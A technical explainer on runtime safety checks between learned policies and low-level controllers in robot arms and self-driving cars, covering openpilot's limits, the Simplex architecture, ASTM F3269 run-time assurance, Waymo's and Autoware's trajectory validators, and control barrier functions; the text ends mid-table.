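# Safety checks between learned policies and low-level controllers in robots and self-driving cars

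## Learned policies, low-level controllers and the commands between them

Many robots and self-driving cars split control of their movement between two pieces of software. A high-level policy turns camera images and other sensor readings into a command, such as a path for the next few seconds or a small movement of the gripper. The policy is usually a neural network trained on recordings of people driving or manipulating objects, and some policies also take a written instruction. A low-level controller, which is faster and much simpler, turns the command into signals for motors, steering and brakes.

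When people can read the command, software can inspect it before the machine moves. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible to satisfy a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. A checker only accepts or rejects the command, and after a rejection the machine switches to a fallback such as a controlled stop. Both depend on an interface, which is a defined quantity that one component passes to the next and that affects the resulting action. Engineers disagree about how many interfaces a machine should have, because an interface simple enough to inspect can also lose information.

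### One arm and one car, from sensor to motor

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, for two table-top tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and pushing a drawer shut. They used a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps images and words to robot actions. Its inputs are colour images from a wrist camera and a camera that views the whole scene, the joint readings and the written instruction. The VLA runs 15 times a second, and each command specifies a displacement of the gripper and a width for its opening. VLAs often compute a short sequence of such actions at once, called a "chunk", and the robot carries out the first few before the model computes a new chunk from fresh images.

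The safety filter sits at this point. Object-detection software, separate from the VLA, finds the obstacle in the image, and depth measurements give its position and size. The filter then changes any displacement that would make the gripper hit the obstacle. The arm's controller runs at 1,000 cycles a second, so it completes about 67 cycles between commands.

San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, describe what such a controller does in those cycles; Huang and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with the same CRISP software. The controller takes a target pose, meaning a position and orientation for the gripper, and always tracks the most recent one. In one of its modes it simulates a spring and a damper between the gripper and the target:

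$$\tau = J^{\top}\left(K_p\, e - K_d\, J\dot q\right)$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the target pose and the actual one, $\dot q$ holds the joint velocities, and $J$ is the matrix that converts joint velocities into gripper velocity. The user chooses the stiffness $K_p$ and the damping $K_d$. The result $\tau$ is a torque for each joint. Further terms compensate for gravity and friction and push a joint back as it nears the end of its range. The software also limits torques and smooths sudden jumps in the target. None of this uses information about the objects on the table, so a command to move through a teacup would reach the motors like any other.

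The car's chain looks much the same in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. A neural network takes the road camera's images and outputs a path, along with estimates of any vehicle ahead. Planning software turns these into a curvature and an acceleration. A control loop compares them with the car's measured state and computes steering and acceleration signals. A final program translates the signals into messages for the CAN bus, the wiring that a car's electronic units share to communicate. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial reading of the source code, the camera and network run at 20 cycles a second and the control loop at 100. A small separate device, the panda, sits between openpilot's computer and the car. A variable on the panda determines whether control messages may enter the bus, according to comma.ai's *Understanding the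 openpilot Safety Model*.

Speed is one reason to separate the learned policy from the low-level controller. A large network cannot produce commands a thousand times a second, and an arm pressing on a table needs corrections in less than 67 milliseconds. The other reason is that learned commands are rough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, list the usual defects of learned driving plans: successive plans disagree with one another, speeds jump, and the far end of the plan is unreliable. Classical tracking controllers assume a smooth trajectory that the vehicle can follow.

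This mismatch can cause a failure even when each part works as designed. *Lao Siji* (2026) connects a driving policy adapted from openpilot to a simulator's controller, which tracks positions and has no penalty for steering. In 32 of 433 test scenes, the raw plan called for harder braking than the brakes could deliver, and the controller steered instead and spun the car. *Lao Siji* fixes this with a layer between the policy and the controller that keeps the planned path but recomputes the car's target speed along it every tenth of a second.

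### What a command can contain

The commands in use range from a sentence to a motor torque, and a check can establish different things at each level.

| Command | Example | What a person can check | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask in words | "Pick up the cup" | Whether the step makes sense for the job | Whether the step is on a list of permitted skills |
| Trajectory | Positions for the next few seconds, with times | Whether the path, drawn over the camera image, stays in the lane | Collisions, road edges, speed and acceleration along the whole path |
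| Velocity | 0.5 m/s forward, turning slowly left | Direction and speed | Speed limits, and stopping distance if the velocity persists |
| Gripper displacement | 2 cm left, 1 cm down | Direction of the next small movement | Step length, and entry into a forbidden region, given the current pose |
| Joint target | An angle for each of seven joints | Very little without a model of the arm | Joint limits, and the position of every link after a geometric calculation |
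| Torque | A turning force for each joint | Almost nothing | Motor limits and rate of change; the resulting motion only with a model of masses and contacts |

A machine can use several of these at once. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes Hi Robot, in which one model writes the next subtask in plain language and a second model turns it into robot commands. Anyone can read the subtask, but Zhong and colleagues note that language is ambiguous and poor at describing dexterous movement. Approving "pick up the cup" therefore doesn't determine how fast the arm will move or what it will knock over on the way. In a system named DoReMi, the language model also writes constraints alongside the plan, and a vision model checks for violations while the robot moves.

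For cars, a trajectory is arguably the easiest command to check. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that software can test a trajectory against the drivable area, collisions, comfort and the intended route before a controller follows it. Steering and throttle values are much harder to constrain because their effects depend on the vehicle and its speed.

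For robot arms, the choice between gripper coordinates and joint angles is closer. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, note that geometry can convert either into the other, but the conversion from gripper to joints breaks down near certain arm postures. There, a displacement that looks harmless in gripper coordinates can require a joint to swing violently, and a filter that checks only the gripper can miss this motion. Policies rarely output torque, because learning to do so takes too many examples.

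Feng and colleagues also compared absolute targets ("go to this point") with displacements ("move this far from here") in more than 13,000 real-world trials, and displacements consistently performed better. On a single arm, with a policy trained by ordinary regression, they raised the mean progress score from 69.0 to 89.6 for gripper commands and from 77.3 to 88.0 for joint commands. Displacements are slightly harder to check, however, because a checker must also know where each one starts. Some systems measure each step of a chunk from the previous predicted step, so prediction errors add up. If the errors in a chunk of $k$ steps have total size at most $\delta$, the worst-case error in the executed positions grows to about $(2k+1)\delta/\pi$, roughly 32 times $\delta$ for fifty steps. A limit on the length of each step would not catch this drift, since every step can be short while their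 sum is far off. Other systems measure each step from the robot's pose at the start of the chunk, which keeps the worst-case error at $\delta$.

Real commands often mix several types of quantity. For a mobile robot with two arms, one version of the policy in *Pixel* (2026) outputs 23 numbers, which give a target for every joint and a velocity for the base. *Plug, Play and Comply* (2026) reports that some VLA systems now output stiffness and damping as well as motion, so the policy also sets how hard the arm pushes back on contact. A filter that checks only positions would treat a light touch and a hard shove the same way. Commands can also be latent representations, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training. Zhong and colleagues call them uninterpretable. One component does pass them to another, but a checker has nothing to compare them with.

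### Two interfaces under one name

Arguments about "the interface" in a self-driving car often confuse two different interfaces. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical pipeline, in which perception software passes on the drivable area and a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software adds where the other road users will probably go. Planning software uses all this to produce a trajectory, which control software converts into throttle, brake and steering.

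The interface between perception and planning therefore carries a description of the world, and the interface between policy and controller carries a request for motion. Guan and colleagues argue that hand-designed object lists discard information in the sensor data, and that engineers tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving. These objections apply to the first interface but not to the trajectory sent through the second. Huang and colleagues' arm omits the first and keeps the second. Its VLA maps images to a displacement without an object list, but the displacement is explicit, so a filter can change it. The filter needs to locate the obstacle, so a separate detector runs beside the policy.

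In the late 1980s, ALVINN mapped road images directly to steering commands, and NVIDIA did the same with a modern network in 2016. When *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* appeared in 2020, most learned driving models still output steering and speed for the next moment. According to Guan and colleagues, trajectories had become the dominant output in research by 2026.

### End-to-end training and monolithic architecture

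The term "end-to-end" causes a similar confusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that the term describes a way of training and does not specify the network's architecture. End-to-end training adjusts all the learned parts together by passing the error signal back from the final output to the first layer. A monolithic architecture is a single network that turns sensor data into actuator signals, with no defined interface inside it. Engineers can also train several separate modules end to end, as Waymo does.

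Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12 (2024) as an example of a monolithic system, in which a single network maps camera input to vehicle actuation. Outsiders can verify little of this, and Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and its British rival Wayve play down the modularity of their systems for marketing reasons.

Wang and colleagues' driving system is an intermediate case. The planner outputs a route in metres and a set of probabilities over target speeds, which a learned controller turns into throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times a second. Training passes the error back through a model of the vehicle to both the controller and the planner. The planner also has its own training loss, which keeps its routes close to those that expert drivers took. Without a constraint like this, joint training could turn the planner's output into numbers that suit the controller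 but no longer describe a route.

Yet the controller in this system also receives internal features of the scene, alongside the route and speed, so that it can compensate for planning mistakes. The route is still an interface because the action depends on it, but the action also depends on these features. A program that approves the route therefore approves only part of what determines the steering.

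An auxiliary output is weaker still, because engineers read it out of the network for training or inspection and the action need not depend on it. If a network draws lane lines on a screen while the controller follows a separately computed path, the path can be wrong even when the lane lines are perfect. Guan and colleagues separate signals that serve only in training from those that remain visible when the vehicle drives, such as a map of occupied space or a written rationale. But even a visible, plausible rationale can have no influence on the steering. The test for influence is to change the output, hold everything else constant, and see whether the action changes.

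### What makes an interface debuggable

An engineer looking for a fault wants physical units first, because values in metres and seconds can be compared with the width of a lane or the strength of the brakes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses physical units to locate where learned plans exceed a car's motion limits, and finds that these violations are concentrated in the interior of the plan.

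The quantity also needs a fixed meaning. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* notes that the same steering-wheel angle produces different turns in cars of different geometry, so a recorded angle is meaningful only for the model of car that produced it. The inverse of the turning radius describes the same turn for every car.

Logs should record what the machine did as well as what the policy requested. In *DrivingBench* (2026), vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla while the software recorded timestamped commands and measurements for replay beside the video. When the models requested 180 degrees at the steering wheel, the wheel reached a median of only 129 degrees. An engineer who saw only the commands would have thought the car turned more sharply than it did, and would probably have concluded from the video alone that the model had requested too little steering.

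Finally, someone can replay or replace the commands that pass between the policy and the controller. The trajectory-optimization work just mentioned leaves the driving model frozen, recomputes the intermediate waypoints of its plan, and sends the revised plan to the same controller. San José Pro and colleagues' arm accepts target poses from a human operator or a learned policy through the same interface. If the arm follows the human well and the policy badly, the controller is probably sound, and the search for the fault can move to the policy. Replaying a recorded trajectory is a good way to test a car's controller, but it reconstructs the original drive poorly because other drivers react to what the car does.

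Engineers draw three conclusions from this. Some would keep the readable commands and put an independent check on each one before it reaches the motors. Others would remove the intermediate interfaces, because they think any quantity people define in advance leaves out information the task needs. Others would keep a few structured interfaces and train through them, so that the parts adapt to one another while the commands stay readable.

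## The case for an independent check on every command

People who want an independent check argue that engineers can't prove a learned policy safe, because nobody can list all the camera images it will receive or work out in advance what it will do with each one. Road tests only sample its behaviour, and retraining the policy puts the old results in doubt. A short program that compares each command with a few limits is much easier to verify, because engineers can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. If that program sees every command before the motors do, and can replace a bad one with something safe, the proof covers the whole machine, however large or opaque the policy is.

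Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that is too complicated to verify, and bubble sort, which is slow but has a proof of correctness. The fast program runs behind a small verified component that lets it reorder the items but never add, delete or alter one. When the program finishes, the component reads through the list once to confirm the order, and a timer limits how long the program can run. If the order is wrong or the time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output may be slow, but it is correct whatever the fast program contains. Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting under the same guarantee.

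Running two different complicated programs side by side would not give this guarantee. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, reliability comes from the simple core, not from diversity. The same reasoning applies to learned components in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), where the learned part may still contain surprises but the components around it keep them from affecting safety.

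A program can confirm that a list is sorted, but nobody can define the correct steering angle for every moment of a drive. Sha therefore proposes checking whether the machine could still recover after carrying out a command, which is easier than checking whether the command is correct.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Sha and his colleagues built this question into a design called the Simplex architecture, which they developed in the 1990s. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify, and a rule for choosing between them. With a learned policy as the untrusted controller, each control cycle runs as follows:

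1. The policy proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and the trusted controller takes over.

Let $R$ be the safe set, meaning the states in which the safety constraint holds and from which the trusted controller can keep it. If $x$ is the current state, $\pi(x)$ the policy's command, $\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)$ the trusted controller's command and $f$ a model that predicts the next state, the rule is

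$$u=\begin{cases}\pi(x) & \text{if } f(x,\pi(x))\in R\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the machine starts in $R$, it stays in $R$, because every command that passes the test leaves it there and the trusted controller keeps it there whenever a command fails. This holds for any $\pi$, as long as the model $f$ is accurate and the sensors measure $x$ correctly.

The rule is predictive because a trusted controller cannot prevent a collision if it takes over too late. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry, with a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s², needs $v^2/2b$, or about 33 metres, to stop. If the system needs 0.3 seconds to detect the problem and apply the brakes, the car covers another 6 metres, so the switch must come at least 39 metres from the lorry. If the monitor waited until 20 metres, the car would hit the lorry at more than 45 km/h even if the fallback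 worked perfectly.

A weaker fallback forces an earlier switch. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs about 73 metres to stop, and the monitor has to reject many approaches that a competent driver would consider normal. The policy's freedom therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The newer controller normally flies the aircraft, but it should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could stabilise it.

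*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design to neural-network policies and made the rule more permissive. Its safety controller computes a recovery when one is needed instead of using a fixed manoeuvre. It simulates the policy for the next $T$ steps and does nothing if the simulated run stays safe. If the run becomes unsafe, an optimisation program searches for a safe sequence of commands that begins with the policy's own command. If it finds none, it searches again without that restriction and replaces the policy's command with the first one in the new sequence. If this search also fails, a violation is unavoidable according to the model, but the warning comes up to $T$ steps early, which leaves some time for a more drastic measure.

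But this flexibility weakens the original argument. The safety controller must now solve up to two optimisation problems in a cycle, which can take much longer than running the policy. Zhou and colleagues' optimiser also treats the safety constraint as a heavy penalty, so when it finds no safe answer it returns the least bad one available. This design is sensible, but it is far more complex than bubble sort. Zhou and colleagues also found it worthwhile to retrain the policy on the safety controller's corrections, because frequent switching between the two makes the machine perform worse.

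### What aviation demands of the small component

Aircraft designers face the same problem with software they cannot certify. They normally have to produce evidence for each piece of software before it flies, which the industry calls design-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes an alternative called run-time assurance. The standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, allows an aircraft to use a "complex function" without such evidence, including a machine-learning system, if certified components around it can detect misbehaviour and take over.

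Run-time assurance uses four kinds of component. An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both. A switch determines whose output reaches the rest of the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions serve as fallbacks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that these components need the same level of assurance that regulators would have required of the complex function. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the highest level. Run-time assurance therefore keeps the same standard of proof but applies it to components that can meet it.

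ASTM also distinguishes two boundaries. The predefined bounds are the limits of safe operation, and the trigger threshold is the earlier point at which the monitor must act. In the lorry example, contact with the lorry breaks the predefined bounds, and the trigger threshold is 39 metres from the lorry. The gap must be wide enough to allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If the aircraft leaves the predefined bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed, even if the monitor raised the alarm. A wide gap also has drawbacks, so ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

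A monitor and a fallback are useful only where both work. ASTM expresses this as a formula for coverage:

$$D_{\text{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Here $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating conditions in which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. Designers must establish both sets in advance and keep the aircraft inside the overlap. By the same formula, a car whose only fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder would have no coverage on a bridge without one, even with a perfect monitor.

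The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s already works this way, and ASTM uses it as a worked example. It leaves the pilot in control until a crash into terrain is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground. The pilot is the complex function here, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The argument is easier to make for this system than for a car in traffic, because terrain doesn't move and a climb is nearly always a good fallback.

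ASTM intends F3269 to let designers replace the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, since the safety argument never depended on that function. This may be the most attractive part of the standard for developers of learned policies, because a company could retrain its policy without starting the safety case again. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. F3269 contains requirements but no measurements of how many accidents such systems prevent.

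Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the same division of labour "doer/checker". The names vary, but the roles correspond closely:

| Role | Simplex | ASTM F3269 | Doer/checker | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes commands | Complex controller | Complex function | Doer | Driving model and control software |
| Decides whether they pass | Monitor and switching rule | Safety monitor and switch | Checker | Safety code on the panda |
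| Takes over | Simple controller | Recovery function | Separate fallback | Human driver |

A checker can also lose its independence through a small design mistake. Suppose it intervenes only when the main computer stops sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. A timer on that computer can keep producing the heartbeat after the planning software has crashed, so the car follows bad trajectories while the checker does nothing. To make this design safe, engineers would have to certify the software that produces the trajectories, which they were trying to avoid. To address such cases, Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers planned for.

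### openpilot's limits on steering and acceleration

The safety code in openpilot is close to the small component that Sha had in mind. It runs on the panda, the device between openpilot's computer and the car's wiring, and doesn't use the driving model. After starting, the panda sends nothing until openpilot selects the car's safety mode. It then passes control messages only after the driver turns on cruise control, and stops when the driver brakes or cancels it.

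comma.ai sets out two requirements in its *Safety* document. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also never change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely, so the software limits the steering and acceleration it can request. comma.ai takes these limits from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. For steering, they mean that the car needs 0.9 seconds at the maximum permitted command to move one metre sideways.

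Moving one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². On a wide motorway lane, one metre is roughly the gap between the side of a centred car and the lane marking, so in the worst case a faulty model could push the car to the edge of its lane in just under a second. The limit gives an attentive driver time to grab the wheel, but a distracted driver could easily react too late.

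The limits on acceleration and braking work in a similar way. In one version of openpilot's code for Toyota cars, the control software requests at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, below the permitted maximum of 2.0 m/s², and at most 3.5 m/s² of braking. The braking limit protects against needless sudden stops, but it also applies when hard braking is necessary. Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes almost 130 metres, so in an emergency the driver has to brake harder than openpilot can.

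None of these checks uses any information about the road. Steering gently into a parked truck would satisfy every limit, and so would failing to brake. comma.ai defends this design in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* by arguing that openpilot is a Level 2 system, which a person supervises at all times. In such a system "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver can take over. On this view, the software only has to avoid sudden actions that the driver can't correct.

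Relying on the driver as the fallback keeps the checker very simple, but the driver may be looking at a phone. openpilot therefore also monitors the driver with a camera and raises an alert when it detects distraction. ASTM similarly advises aircraft designers to consider whether a recovery function is available before relying on it. The driver-monitoring code doesn't run on the panda, so the safety argument depends on more software than the panda's. comma.ai asks people who modify openpilot to leave both the driver-monitoring code and the panda's code unchanged.

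comma.ai also claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and invites people to experiment with the model, the tuning and the sensors. This is ASTM's argument about upgrades in a more casual form. The claim is reasonable if "functional safety" means enforcing the two requirements, but whether the car hits anything obviously does depend on the network. The carmaker provides another layer of protection, because openpilot uses the steering messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the car applies its own limits to these.

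Anyone can read the safety code and check that the software enforces its limits, which is more than most companies allow. If a modified version of openpilot changes that code, comma.ai requires it to keep the full set of safety tests and pass them all, and bars it from using the openpilot name. comma.ai says it tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in cars, but its safety document gives no results and no estimate of how many crashes the limits prevent.

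### Checking a path against a map

A car without an attentive driver needs a checker that has some information about the car's surroundings. Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving software, is building one for learned planners. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes four steps from conventional software to end-to-end driving: learned planning, then learned perception as well, then a single learned driving model, and finally a hybrid. The project aims to keep the core interfaces the same throughout, so that users can adopt learned components one at a time and keep a rule-based planner where they prefer one.

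In this design, a "generator" produces candidate trajectories, and a "selector" tests them and sends one to the controller. The generator may be anything from the existing rule-based software to a company's proprietary network. Autoware calls the third step "monolithic", but its example of such a model still outputs a trajectory. That model removes the interface between perception and planning but keeps the one between policy and controller, which the selector needs.

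The selector gathers the latest candidates from the learned planner and from a backup planner that follows the centre of the lane. A safety gate then discards any candidate that fails a check, and a ranking program scores the rest on safety risk, source and optional quality measures. Developers can add their own checks to the built-in ones, which cover traffic lights, crosswalks, the vehicle's physical limits, and map boundaries that the car must not cross.

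These checks go well beyond openpilot's, since a trajectory through a red light can satisfy every limit on acceleration. They also depend on much more, including a current map and other software that recognises the colour of the light. The documentation doesn't list collisions with other vehicles among the built-in checks, so developers can't assume that passing the gate means the path is clear.

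The fallback matters as much as the gate. Autoware's learned Diffusion Planner produces only one trajectory at a time by default, so if the gate rejects it, the backup planner's trajectory may be the only one left. Following the centre of the lane is easy to verify and often safe, but it's a bad response to a car that has stopped there. Simplex would require evidence that the backup can recover from any state in which the gate might switch to it, and Autoware's description of the selector includes no such evidence.

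Most of this is still a plan. The selector's code is available, but Autoware 2.0.0 doesn't launch it, and users choose either the rule-based or the learned planner at start-up. Autoware's description of the architecture includes no test of whether the gate makes a learned planner safer.

### A checker that is itself learned

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so the company can't rely on a person to take over. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Waymo said that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories from its learned driving model. The system is trained end to end, and the model passes learned numerical features between its parts, but it also outputs explicit descriptions of objects and road elements. Waymo says these outputs make it possible to validate the car's behaviour as it drives.

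Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer in more detail. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale, and contrasts it with networks that turn pixels directly into steering commands.

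So far this resembles Simplex, but Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good outcomes, and it produces the kind of component that Sha assumes nobody can verify. A small conventional program inside the layer may well enforce the physical limits while learned software judges collisions and traffic rules, but Waymo hasn't said how it divides the work. If a learned component ultimately decides whether a path is safe, the proof about a small checker no longer applies to the machine, and Waymo needs the same kind of statistical evidence for the layer as for the driving model.

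There are still good reasons to use a learned checker, because judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what a cyclist or an oncoming car will do. A few fixed rules would either miss dangers or stop the car constantly. A second learned system could catch many of the first one's mistakes, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. But according to Waymo's December post, the part of the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the checker may depend on some of the same computation as the policy and could share its errors.

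Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. His view carries weight because Waymo says it has tried such systems, but the article gives no figures from those trials. Axios also observes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour Waymo itself, given its long head start.

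Waymo's claims about the layer therefore remain unsupported by published tests. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. To judge the layer itself, outsiders would need to know how often it rejects a trajectory, how often the rejected trajectory would have caused harm, and how many dangerous trajectories it lets through. Neither post gives any of these numbers. In their 2026 review of research on end-to-end driving, Guan and colleagues still list safety assurance while the vehicle is driving as an open problem.

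## How a controller limits the commands it receives

openpilot's safety code compares each request with a few fixed numbers, while Waymo's validation layer has to judge whether a whole path risks a collision. Engineers have several methods between these extremes. The simplest need only the machine's own limits. The more demanding ones also need the positions of obstacles, a model of how the machine moves, or assumptions about what other drivers will do, and they offer stronger guarantees in return.

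### Clamps, rate limits and timers

A robot needs some protection even against commands that make no sense. unilabsim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on real robots, lists the checks that belong between the policy and the motors:

- A format check rejects a command with the wrong number of values, or with a value that is infinite or undefined.
- A range clamp moves any joint target outside the joint's limits back to the nearest permitted angle.
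- A step limit rejects or shortens a command that asks for too large a change in one step.
- A rate limit, which comes after the clamps, spreads a large change over several cycles.
- A watchdog timer triggers a safe response if no fresh command arrives in time.

The guide adds a monitor for the robot's tilt and a stop button that cuts the motor torque whatever the software is doing.

These checks require little more than a table of limits and a clock, and they keep values outside the limits from reaching the motors, whatever the policy outputs. Engineers can test them without the policy. The unilabsim guide suggests injecting an undefined value, then an out-of-range joint target, then cutting off commands mid-run and confirming that the controller enters its safe state. The guide warns that its example for the G1 humanoid robot is a simulated prototype and lacks the safety loop that a production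 robot would need.

When a controller stops receiving commands, the right response depends on the type of command. Holding the last safe target works for joint angles, because the arm moves there and stops. If the last command was a velocity, holding it would keep the robot moving with no policy in control, so the controller should reduce the velocity to zero.

Like openpilot's limits, these checks don't account for the surroundings. At 15 commands a second, a limit of 2 cm per step allows a gripper to move at 0.3 m/s. A gripper moving at that speed toward a wall 0.3 m away would hit it after one second, even though every step passed the check.

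### A speed limit that depends on distance

To keep a robot away from a wall, a filter must limit the robot's approach speed based on where the wall is. A control barrier function (CBF), written $h(x)$, measures how far the state $x$ is from violating the safety constraint. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a wall, $h$ can be the robot's distance from it.

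Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo's work in the 1940s. Nagumo showed that a system stays in the safe set exactly when $h$ does not decrease at the edge. This is not much use as a filter, because it places no restriction on the robot until it touches the wall. Some later methods required $h$ never to decrease anywhere, so the robot could never move closer to the wall at all. The modern condition is a compromise:

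$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance. It can approach quickly from far away, more slowly when it is near, and not at all once $h$ reaches zero. To see why this is sufficient, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}h\right)=e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h+\alpha h\right)\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

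If $h$ starts positive, it stays positive.

The filter then has to find the allowed command closest to the one the policy requested. Suppose the robot follows $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state changes without a command and $g$ describes the effect of the command $u$. If the policy requests $u_\pi$, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

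This is a quadratic program, since it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly, and an explicit formula gives the solution when there is only one constraint and no limit on the command. If $u_\pi$ already satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged.

Take a mobile robot with a wall 0.3 m in front of it and $\alpha=2$ per second, and assume that it carries out velocity commands immediately. The policy requests 1.0 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways. Forward motion reduces the distance at speed $v_x$, so $\dot h=-v_x$ and the condition becomes

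$$-v_x\ge-2\times0.3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_x\le0.6\ \text{m/s}$$

The filter returns 0.6 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways. It keeps the sideways speed unchanged because altering it would move the command further from the request without helping to avoid the wall. In effect, the filter limits the forward speed, and the limit shrinks as the robot nears the wall. If the policy keeps requesting 1.0 m/s, the robot is about 4 cm from the wall after one second and continues to slow down without touching it.

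The correction also changes the robot's heading from 27 to 40 degrees off the forward direction. That may help it get past an obstacle, but it could spoil a task that requires following a line. The quadratic program has no term for staying on the path unless engineers add one.

Real robots don't follow commands perfectly, so engineers subtract a margin from $h$. If the robot can end up 5 cm closer to the wall than its commands imply, $h$ falls to 0.25 m and the forward limit to 0.5 m/s. This margin has little effect in open space, but it rules out any task that requires the robot to come within 5 cm of the wall.

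Errors in the model have a similar effect. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a CBF under disturbances keeps the system in a somewhat larger set than the original one. In the wall example, if a sloping floor carries the robot towards the wall at 0.1 m/s and the model omits the slope, the filter guarantees only $\dot h\ge-2h-0.1$. The distance can then settle at −0.05 m, or 5 cm past the line, which the margin above would just cover. The filter also helps the robot recover, because the condition requires $h$ to rise when it is negative.

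The condition applies at every instant, but a filter that runs 15 times a second holds each command for 67 milliseconds. With $\alpha=2$ this is harmless, since the robot uses up at most 13% of its remaining distance per cycle. With $\alpha=20$ the filter would permit 6 m/s with 0.3 m remaining, and the robot would travel 0.4 m before the next command. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a discrete-time version of the condition, in which $h$ at the next step must be at least $(1-\eta)$ times its current value, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

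### Limits on braking

The wall example assumed that the robot could change its velocity immediately. A robot that follows the limit $v=\alpha h$ has to decelerate at $\alpha v$ as $h$ shrinks. At 0.6 m/s this is $2\times0.6=1.2$ m/s². A robot that can brake at only 1.0 m/s² can't follow the limit, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

At 0.3 m the consequences are mild, because this robot can stop from 0.6 m/s in 0.18 m. The problem is worse further out, where the same formula permits much higher speeds:

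| Distance to wall | Speed that the filter permits ($\alpha=2$) | Braking needed to follow the limit | Distance needed to stop at 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
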